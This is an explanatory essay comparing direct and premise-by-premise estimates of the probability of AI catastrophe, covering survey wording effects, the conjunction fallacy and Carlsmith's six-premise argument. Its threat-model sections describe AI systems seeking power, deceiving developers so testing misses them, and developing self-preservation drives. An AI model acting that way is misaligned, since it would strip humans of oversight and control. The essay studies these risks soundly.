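# Direct estimates and premise-by-premise estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe

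## Two ways to reach a probability of AI catastrophe

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. There is no standard method for estimating it. Some people make a *direct estimate*, giving a single figure for the whole question. Others use a *decomposition*, splitting the question into parts, estimating each part and computing the answer from them. In one kind of decomposition, the *premise chain*, every premise has to be true for the catastrophe to happen, so the forecaster multiplies the probabilities.

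Take two invented forecasters with the same question in front of them: will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2050? The first thinks it over and answers 10%. The second writes down five premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. Companies build AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work: 80%.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals that conflict with what people want: 60%.
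3. Those systems get enough access to money, computers and infrastructure to do harm on a global scale: 50%.
4. People fail to stop them: 40%.
5. The damage is permanent and bad enough to count as existential: 30%.

The product is 0.0288, or about 2.9%, less than a third of the first answer.

These two may have read the same papers and talked to the same people. The first could be relying on impressions not tied to any one premise, such as a sense of how carefully AI companies behave under pressure. The second had to consider at premise 4 how people would respond, which the first may never have done. Small differences on each premise can also produce a gap of this size. Five premises at 49% each multiply to about 3%, and five at 63% multiply to about 10%. Few people could say with confidence whether their hunch about a premise should be 49% or 63%.

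Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans was "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He gave one figure for the whole question, with no numbers for its parts. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI instead treats the catastrophe as requiring six conditions to all hold, according to the forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*.

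Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, whose own figure is 10–20%, has said that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). A premise chain doesn't avoid this, because the splitting has to stop somewhere, and each of the second forecaster's five numbers is itself a direct estimate of a smaller question.

### What a probability of a one-off event expresses

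A 30% chance of rain refers loosely to how often it rains over many similar days, but there is no such series of cases for AI catastrophe. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out, a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. A 10% probability of AI catastrophe therefore has to mean either a person's degree of belief or the degree to which the available evidence supports the claim. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* illustrates the first meaning with a coin that has landed but is covered by a hand, where "50% heads" describes only the onlooker's ignorance. Philosophers often define a degree of belief as a fair price. At 10%, a person would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. The definition depends on the price the person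 considers fair, so it still applies to AI catastrophe, where nobody could enjoy the winnings. The price also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Inside an AI lab, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

### Outcome, date and conditions

Published p(doom) figures range from almost zero to almost one, but not all of that spread reflects disagreement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives three reasons the figures are hard to compare: many people don't give a time frame, they mean different things by "doom", and their answers depend heavily on what they assume about AI development and society's response to it.

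Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe can differ in which outcomes they count. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 25% for things going "really, really badly", which could cover much more. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three outcomes: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, possibly with everyone alive and materially comfortable. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds that the term "existential catastrophe" has no uniform usage. Adding outcomes to a definition can raise the probability but cannot lower it.

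The period an estimate covers matters just as much. Someone who believes in a steady risk of 1% a year should give a probability of about 10% for the next ten years and about 52% for the period from 2026 to 2100. Without their dates, those two answers look like the views of an optimist and a pessimist.

Conditions are the easiest of the three to lose when quoting an estimate. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if it arrives without more robust alignment. Suppose a reader interprets that conditional expectation as a 70% probability, and puts 30% on anyone building superintelligence without more robust alignment. The probability of losing control by this route is then 21%, and quoting the 70% as a p(doom) would more than triple it. Adding even one word might change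 the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reused a question from a survey of AI researchers with "unimpeded" added in brackets, and lists the addition as one likely reason, among several, that its audience gave much higher answers than the researchers had.

### The chain rule

The 70% in that example is a *conditional probability*: the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. Its definition is a ratio,

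P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A),

provided P(A) is above zero. Multiply both sides by P(A) and the result is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Do the same again with a third claim, treating "A and B" as a single claim, and the result is the *chain rule* for three premises:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Longer chains add one factor per premise, and each factor assumes everything before it.

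Suppose Anna is coming to dinner. She leaves work on time on 70% of evenings. When she leaves on time, she catches the six o'clock train 90% of the time. When she has left on time and caught that train, she arrives by seven 95% of the time. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 60%. The 90% must be based only on evenings when she leaves on time, because including the other evenings would lower it.

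The multiplication rule is exact because it follows from the definition of conditional probability, and it does not require the premises to be independent. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about a two-step version, in which they multiply the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe by the probability of an existential outcome given that catastrophe. So when a premise chain gives a bad answer, either some of the inputs are wrong or the forecaster has left something out.

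Anna's example illustrates the second fault. The 60% is the chance that she leaves on time, catches the train and arrives by seven. If on another 5% of evenings she misses the train but takes a taxi and still arrives by seven, her total chance of arriving by seven is 65%. Sienicki and Sienicki account for such alternatives by adding a second term to the product for the probability of an existential outcome without the catastrophe they specified, for instance through a gradual loss of human say over institutions. Omitting that term assumes that its value is zero. A product of probabilities also can't exceed its smallest factor, so the second forecaster's 30% for premise 5 limits the product to at most 30%, whatever the other four numbers are.

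### Terms for judging a forecast

A set of probabilities is *coherent* if it obeys the rules of probability, including the chain rule. Suppose the first forecaster accepts all five of the second's premises and numbers, sees no other route to catastrophe, and still says 10%. These probabilities are incoherent, and a forecaster who bet on them could be made to lose money. An opponent sells the forecaster a ticket for 10 cents that pays one dollar if catastrophe occurs, then bets 2.88 cents on premise 1 at the odds implied by the forecaster's probability. If premise 1 comes true, the bet returns 3.6 cents, which the opponent bets on premise 2. The stake grows to 6 cents, then 12, then 30, then a full dollar if all five premises hold, which covers the ticket. If any premise fails, the opponent loses the stake but owes nothing on the ticket. Either way the opponent keeps 7.12 cents. Philosophers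 call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theorem that people with coherent probabilities are safe from one. Coherence alone does not determine whether the forecaster should change the 10% or one of the five premise probabilities.

*Calibration* means that events happen about as often as a forecaster's probabilities imply, so about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen. *Underconfidence* means giving probabilities closer to 50% than one's evidence or record warrants, such as calling events 70% likely when 90% of them happen.

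A good forecaster needs more than calibration. Someone who knows nothing about the questions can be perfectly calibrated by answering 50% to every one in a set where half the events happen. The *Brier score* separates this person from better-informed forecasters. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, while saying 90% about events of which 90% happen scores 0.09.

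The *log-odds* of a probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). They are 0 at 50%, about −2.2 at 10% and about −4.6 at 1%. Log-odds are useful because equal steps in percentage points are not equal steps in evidence. A drop from 50% to 41% changes the log-odds by less than 0.4, while a drop from 10% to 1%, also nine points, changes them by 2.4.

The *error ratio* measures how far an estimate is from a known true value. It is the larger of the two numbers divided by the smaller. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted that the best AI model would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. Grey and Segerie report that the actual score was 50.3%, which gives an error ratio of about 4.

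### Why nobody can score a p(doom) figure yet

All of these measures except coherence need an outcome, and p(doom) has none. Many of the estimates concern dates decades away or no date at all. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to score the estimates. A lesser catastrophe would also be hard to score, because the definition requires it to be permanent, and a failure to recover by a particular year does not prove that recovery is impossible.

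Waiting to see what happens provides little evidence about which estimate is better, even when the estimates have a deadline. Suppose one person gives a 10% probability of catastrophe in the next decade, another gives 1%, and the decade passes safely. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0001, both excellent. The first person had put 90% on a safe decade and the second 99%, so the outcome favours the second by a factor of only 1.1, although their estimates of the danger differ tenfold. A
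 forecast of one event also cannot establish whether someone is well calibrated, because calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together.

The remaining evidence about the two methods is indirect. One source is their record on questions whose answers can be checked, such as quantities that an experimenter can look up or events that a forecasting tournament can settle within months. It is doubtful how far such a record carries over to an event without precedent. The other source is the way errors arise inside each method. Researchers can work out how a product changes when the probability given to every premise is a little too close to 50%, or test whether rewording a question changes people's direct answers, without knowing the true probability of catastrophe.

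Comparing the methods means asking which errs less and which uses more of what a person knows, and the answers could differ. A direct estimate can draw on years of impressions that the person making it could never list, and still be far off because that person never weighed them against each other. A premise-by-premise estimate may leave out most of those impressions and still be closer to the truth, simply because the person had to think about premise 4.

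## How a direct estimate is formed and what shifts it

People who make a direct estimate of AI catastrophe usually can't say how they arrived at the number, but studies of simpler probability judgements suggest a rough sequence. People first recall examples, arguments and figures they have heard from others. These leave an impression of how likely the event is, which people then turn into a percentage. Each step can go wrong, and the last may be the worst, even though it looks like a formality.

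### What comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how much an estimate can depend on what is easy to remember. They asked one group of students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect to find in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The median answers were 13.4 and 4.7. The second number should have been at least as large as the first, because every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but words ending in "ing" are easier to think of.

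What comes to mind about AI depends partly on what a person has read. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard of it but knew nothing more. This is the argument that advanced AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. This doesn't prove that learning the arguments raises anyone's estimate, because worried people may be more likely to look for them, and only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied. But two experts can give different figures because one has never met an argument the other takes for granted, and a reader can't tell this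 from a single number for the whole question.

### Other people's numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute collected direct estimates in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters, chosen for their accuracy on short-range questions, and 89 experts in AI and other fields relevant to existential risk. They first made forecasts in private, then discussed them in teams for months, with prizes for useful explanations. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

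The discussion had less effect than the organisers had hoped. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, said the median began at 0.5% for the superforecasters and 6% for the AI experts. By the end, the gap in percentage points had roughly halved, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger wasn't sure that argument had caused even this change, since AI was in the news at the time.

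Karger also saw participants rely on published figures. An expert would cite the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. Ord had put the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at about 10%. Existential risk covers more than extinction, so an expert who used this figure for extinction was using an estimate of something broader.

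*Anchoring* is the tendency to start from a number one has seen and stay too close to it. Participants in the tournament could have anchored on its background material, which listed seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%. One participant, who had put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that many others took Ord's figure and Joseph Carlsmith's similar one as the "doomer" position and didn't want to go above it. If so, anchoring held some estimates down. It could equally have pulled sceptics up towards 5%, and without a comparison group that never saw the list, nobody can tell which effect was larger. Another participant thought that perhaps an eighth of their group had copied the structure of Carlsmith's estimate and put in their own numbers, so the tournament's medians are mostly, but not entirely, direct estimates.

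Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that the strongest proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. A proponent who makes this mistake and treats prevailing opinion as evidence is relying on an inflated estimate of that opinion. The same people made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, where they could expect to find out if they were wrong.

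A direct estimate of AI risk may partly reflect things other than the forecaster's views about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. This pattern could come from a general sense of how fragile the world is, or from a habit of using larger numbers.

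The groups' short-range accuracy hasn't shown which one to believe. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's near-term questions, and its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to distrust any low estimate that relied on slow progress but doesn't show how dangerous the faster progress will be.

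### How a story becomes an impression

The best-known evidence against trusting direct judgements concerns *conjunctions*, claims that two or more things are all true. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda as 31, single and outspoken, a former philosophy student who had cared deeply about discrimination and marched against nuclear power. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it, an error called the *conjunction fallacy*.

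Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how well the description fits and report that judgment as a probability. In a version with eight statements about Linda, some people ranked the statements by probability and others ranked them by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group. The average rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98.

Professional forecasters can also give a detailed scenario a higher probability than a broader event that includes it. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and completely suspend relations with the United States that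 year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.) In a similar test on 245 students, the estimates were 2.2% for a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people and 3.1% for a flood of that size caused by an earthquake in California.

An AI catastrophe scenario has the same features as the Polish invasion scenario. Each added step makes the story easier to believe by giving a cause for the next, but can only make the story less probable. Someone who estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe after reading a vivid account of how AI might take over could be reporting how coherent the account is rather than how likely catastrophe is.

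People also seem to judge the probability of a compound event to be too close to the probabilities of its parts, even without a story. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

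This could mislead someone choosing between bets. If nine out of ten marbles in a bag are red, the chance of drawing red seven times in a row, putting the marble back each time, is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. A person who starts from 90% and doesn't come down far enough will wrongly prefer this bet to a coin toss. If only one marble in ten is red, the chance of drawing at least one red in seven draws, again putting the marble back each time, is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. A person who starts from 10% and doesn't go up far enough will wrongly prefer the coin toss.

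These biases could make p(doom) figures either too high or too low. Bar-Hillel's result suggests that people will overestimate the probability of a catastrophe if it requires several things to go wrong together, and underestimate it if any one of many failures would be enough. The Istanbul result is also ambiguous. The two averages can't both be right, but the error could be in the 0.14%, because forecasters who weren't given a cause may have failed to think of one. The usual p(doom) question, like the version without the invasion, names an outcome but no cause, so people who can't imagine how it might come about may answer too low.

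Giving people probabilities for the routes to an outcome, instead of stories about them, can lower their estimate of it. Earlier experiments had found that people judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each route, supposedly because each probability is small. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the data and found that a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect.

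### How robust the conjunction fallacy is

One objection is that the students understood the question differently from the experimenters. If "Linda is a bank teller" suggests that she is *not* a feminist, choosing the other option is reasonable. To try to rule this out, Tversky and Kahneman reworded the statement to make clear that it covered feminist and non-feminist bank tellers alike, and 57% of 75 students still rated the conjunction higher. When they offered a hypothetical $10 bet, 56% of 60 students bet on the conjunction. They also asked 103 practising physicians to rank lists of symptoms by probability. In direct comparisons, an average of 91% ranked an unlikely symptom below a combination of that symptom and a typical one, and 60 of the 62 physicians who were asked said they had read the question as intended. Misreading may explain some of the errors, but it would be hard for it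 to explain all of them.

A better reply is that the error becomes much less common under the right conditions. On a version of the Linda problem that asked for ratings, 82% of undergraduates made the mistake, against 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Changing the wording can reduce the error rate even more. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had a heart attack. 65% gave a higher answer to the second question. When students were instead asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, the error rate dropped to 25%, and to 11% when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55 before estimating the combination.

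Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and they warned that the results don't show how common such errors are elsewhere. The 85% error rate on their Linda problem is therefore weak evidence of what share of p(doom) figures are incoherent.

Still, it is unclear how to apply the remedy to AI catastrophe. Counting works well for 100 men because it is easy to picture the men over 55 with heart attacks as a smaller group inside a larger one. A survey could ask in how many of 100 worlds like this one AI kills everybody, but respondents would have to invent the worlds. Estimating the number of men over 55 first is also itself a small decomposition, so its success only partly supports direct estimates.

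### Wording in surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers described here produced a result similar to the Istanbul one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers that the AI Impacts project collected in 2023 from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those it contacted. The survey used three wordings of its question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and each respondent saw at most one. Two of the wordings had also appeared in a smaller 2022 survey.

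| Cause and period in the question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 149 people, median 5%, mean 15.7% | 1,321 people, median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no time limit | 162 people, median 10%, mean 20.5% | 661 people, median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | not asked | 655 people, median 5%, mean 14.4% |

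People losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the median in the second row should be no higher than in the first. It is twice as high in both years. Naming a cause seems to have raised some researchers' estimates, as mentioning an invasion of Poland did for the forecasters in Istanbul.

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% makes the effect look bigger than it is, because people like round numbers and a modest shift in opinion can move the median to the next popular answer. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 percentage points, which is more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size, but not enormous. Some researchers may also have read the second question as conditional, asking how likely extinction would be *if* people couldn't control AI.

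In another part of the survey, researchers had to assume that AI would one day outperform people at every task, then divide 100% among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The "extremely bad" category, with human extinction as the example, got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. This category looks at least as broad as the one in the table, and assuming that such AI exists should, if anything, raise the probability. Yet the mean was only slightly more than half of 16.2%. Having to assign some probability to good outcomes may have kept some people from giving a very high number for the bad ones.

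The medians for both repeated wordings were the same in 2022 and 2023, although the second survey had several times as many respondents. Over the same period, researchers' forecasts for human-level AI moved 13 to 48 years closer, depending on how the survey phrased the question. A defender of direct estimates could point to the stability of the medians, which shows that they aren't random noise. It could also mean that 5% is a conventional answer that people don't revise much when the evidence changes, though an earlier arrival date needn't change the probability of catastrophe if the question sets no deadline.

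### Turning the impression into a number

The wordings in the AI Impacts surveys changed the median by a factor of two. The Forecasting Research Institute managed a factor of 600,000.

As a comparison for its tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the figures of the superforecasters and the AI experts. For extinction from any cause it was 5%. The researchers then questioned members of the same sample again, this time giving examples of events with known probabilities and asking people to fill in the X in "1 in X". The examples included a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. With this format, the median was 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

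The new version changed both the format and the examples, so the test can't show which mattered more. A follow-up that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris offers some evidence. When the researchers removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Those people seem to have had no particular number in mind and to have used whatever the form offered to convey that the event was very unlikely. On a percentage scale, where many people never go below 1%, "very unlikely" becomes 1% or 2%.

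Karger's other example is Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, Khan expressed optimism and then said "maybe like 15%".

The median of 1 in 30 million doesn't establish the public's true opinion, because a list that includes lightning deaths and future presidents is also an anchor, though a lower one. Neither median is good evidence of what these people believe, and many of them may have had no belief precise enough to measure.

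It is unclear whether changing the format would shift experts' answers as much. When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not run the test on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement of the tournament's results, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had views about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the change of format lowered experts' answers by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, their 3% would become 0.003%.

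Researchers can test which question formats produce more accurate estimates by asking about events whose probabilities are known, such as deaths from bee stings. Karger described an experiment like this in which some formats were producing more accurate answers than others, though it had only a few hundred participants at that point. The results could improve the format of a p(doom) question, but they wouldn't give people the knowledge they lack about AI.

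Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2016) found that people give probabilities closer to 0 or 1 when they think of an event as knowable in principle than when they think of it as random. A researcher who believes the outcome depends on a discoverable fact about how hard AI is to control may therefore say 95% or 2%, while a colleague with much the same evidence who thinks it depends on luck and politics may say 30%. Random noise in people's judgements also tends to push average estimates up when the true probability is small, because there is more room for error above it than below.

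### Direct figures in 2025 and 2026

The table lists recent direct figures, with the outcome and the deadline for each.

| Source | Probability | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September 2026 | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none |
| Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, as Field cited in 2025 | 99% | existential catastrophe | none given |
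| Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, as Field cited in 2025 | effectively zero | existential catastrophe | none given |
| Audience at a Harvard event, paper of March 2026 | median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none |

Hubinger and Amodei could both be right, because Amodei's 25% also covers outcomes that people would survive.

The gap between Yampolskiy's and LeCun's estimates is too large for definitions or question wording to explain much of it. Field's survey found that opinions about AI risk fall into two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. Others expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and they reject most of what the first group believes. A person in either cluster could reach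 an extreme figure without making a mistake with percentages.

The Harvard figures are the hardest to interpret. The median there was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, when they answered the question on which the Harvard one was based. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives two possible reasons for the gap. People who chose to attend a talk on the subject may have been unusually worried, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years or more between the surveys. A third possible reason is that the audience chose from a set of ranges, whereas the researchers typed in a number. Of the three, only the advance of AI gives other people a reason to raise their own estimates. Measuring how much of the gap it explains would require asking AI researchers the 2023 question again, with the same wording and a blank space for the answer.

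## How a chain of premises produces a figure

A forecaster who says only that the probability of AI catastrophe is 5% gives other people little to argue with. The forecaster might think that powerful AI will probably come late, that it will be easy to control, or that people will contain the damage. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) also arrived at about 5%, for a catastrophe by 2070, but he showed his reasoning by listing six premises, giving each a probability and multiplying the probabilities.

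At the time, Carlsmith worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know how seriously to take AI risk. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he recalled his team's hope that a thoughtful outsider who didn't trust its staff could read the work and either come to agree or explain where it went wrong. A premise chain suits that purpose because a critic can accept five of the numbers and dispute the sixth.

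### The six premises

The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

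| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far | Chance that the chain first fails here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
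| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Carlsmith drew on his colleagues' research and on expert opinion for the 65% he gave premise 1, but the report contains no argument for the number, and he invited readers to substitute their own. He gave premise 2 80% because he expected planning and strategic awareness to be necessary, or at least very helpful, for many of the jobs people want AI to do. Most of the remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems would do those jobs well enough.

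Carlsmith assigned premise 3 a probability of only 40% because it requires more than alignment being hard. He did expect it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power, whatever the circumstances. But developers only need a system that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, and they have some control over those. The premise also requires the dangerous systems to look attractive to deploy, and he thought ordinary testing would expose many of them unless they successfully deceived their developers.

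If premises 2 and 3 are true, people are probably building systems that are both dangerous and tempting to deploy. Carlsmith expected the less responsible developers to deploy them and pressure everyone else to follow, so he assigned 65% to premise 4. He didn't go higher mainly because smaller accidents might come first and prompt a response, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. Damage of a trillion dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still fall far short of the permanent loss of human power in premise 5. He assigned 95% to premise 6 and admitted that he hadn't thought about it very much.

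The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

The last column of the table accounts for the other 95%. *AI probability trees*, a summary of Carlsmith's report on the forum LessWrong, sorts possible futures in the same way. About 70% of the chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe comes from premise 1 or premise 3 failing, because either nobody can build the systems by 2070 or building safe ones turns out not to be much harder. Premises 3 and 5 both have a probability of 40%, and doubling either one would double the final answer. Premise 5 has a smaller figure in the column, 8.1% against 31.2%, only because fewer futures reach it.

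### Carlsmith's doubts about his number

Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". Low-end values for all the premises gave him a product of about 1%, and high-end values gave about 40%. Six premises with equal probabilities multiply to 1% if each is 46%, and to 40% if each is 86%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

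He also gave reasons to distrust the method. Anyone estimating premise 4 has to imagine a world where premises 1 to 3 are true, which is hard to do fully. People may therefore treat the premises as less correlated than they are. The answer may also depend on how many premises the author lists. If people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, each extra premise will tend to lower the product.

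The catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy a dangerous one unintentionally. Systems that lack one of the three APS properties might also seek power. Carlsmith therefore called estimates based on his premises lower bounds on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070. He would have added a percentage point or two for these omitted routes, an adjustment he called "especially unprincipled". Adding two points implies a roughly 2% risk if at least one premise is false. The total would still exclude people using AI to seize power, and misaligned AI that causes a catastrophe without seeking power.

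Even so, he did not consider a direct estimate safe. Using very few premises can hide how many separate things have to happen, and a direct estimate hides all of them. He pointed out that biases in one method don't show that another is better, and that some outcomes do need many conditions to hold.

In an appendix he tried to check whether the number of premises mattered, by cutting the chain to three:

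- APS systems become possible and affordable: 65%.
- Building safe ones is much harder than building dangerous but attractive ones: 35%.
- Deployed systems disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe: 20%.

The short version's product is 4.6%, and he rounded both versions to 5%. Their agreement is weak evidence that the number of premises makes no difference, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six and had tried to make the versions agree. The short version drops the requirement for strong incentives, so it covers every future in the long version and some others. Its probability should therefore be at least the long version's 5.1%. The discrepancy is far smaller than his uncertainty, but a reader can find it only because he wrote down the premises and their probabilities.

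Carlsmith's six probabilities partly reflect his impression of the whole scenario, not only his judgement of each premise. The scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that stories of this kind usually turn out wrong. He also knew that the people he talked to most about AI risk were unusually worried about it. He tried to "hazily" allow for both doubts when he chose his probabilities.

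### From 5% to "double-digit"

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his estimate to more than 10%. He didn't publish new probabilities for the six premises, so the new figure is in effect a direct estimate, and readers can't tell which premises he now rates differently.

Carlsmith's later figures are answers to slightly different questions. *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, condensed for an academic book, concludes with a probability of more than 10% that he will live to see AI permanently disempower humanity, so the deadline is the end of his life rather than 2070. In November 2025, shortly before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave no deadline and no probabilities for the steps.

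He attributed part of his pessimism to having spent much of the year working out the most promising plan he could find for aligning superintelligence. The details had made him more worried. He wrote that the plan was either to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem. This seems to bear mostly on premise 3 of his 2021 chain.

### Changing one premise at a time

A premise chain lets people work out what a piece of news would do to the answer. Suppose someone becomes certain that APS systems will be possible by 2070 and keeps Carlsmith's other five numbers. The product rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. If that person also becomes certain about the incentives, it is

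0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099,

or about 10%. This is close to the revised figure of May 2022, but it is only an illustration. Carlsmith didn't give it as his reason for revising.

The calculation also assumes that new evidence about premises 1 and 2 doesn't change the probabilities of the other premises, which is doubtful. In 2021, Carlsmith considered the 50 years to 2070 a long time to make progress on alignment. If APS systems arrive in 2030, researchers will have had less than a decade. Someone who raises the probability of premise 1 because AI is progressing quickly should probably raise that of premise 3 as well, which would bring their overall estimate above 10%.

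Developments up to late 2026 bear most clearly on premise 1. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) collected expected arrival dates for transformative AI, defined as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. The dates run from 2027 to 2047, and the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus in April 2026 was 2032. This definition requires more capability than Carlsmith's, since APS systems need to beat the best humans only at some powerful tasks. Someone who accepts even the latest of these dates should therefore find premise 1's 65% probability by 2070 too low.

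Even people who want to slow AI down don't expect to postpone it until 2070. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That delay would not make premise 1 false, but it could lower the probabilities of premises 3, 4 and 5 by giving people more time to learn how to build safe systems and to respond to failures.

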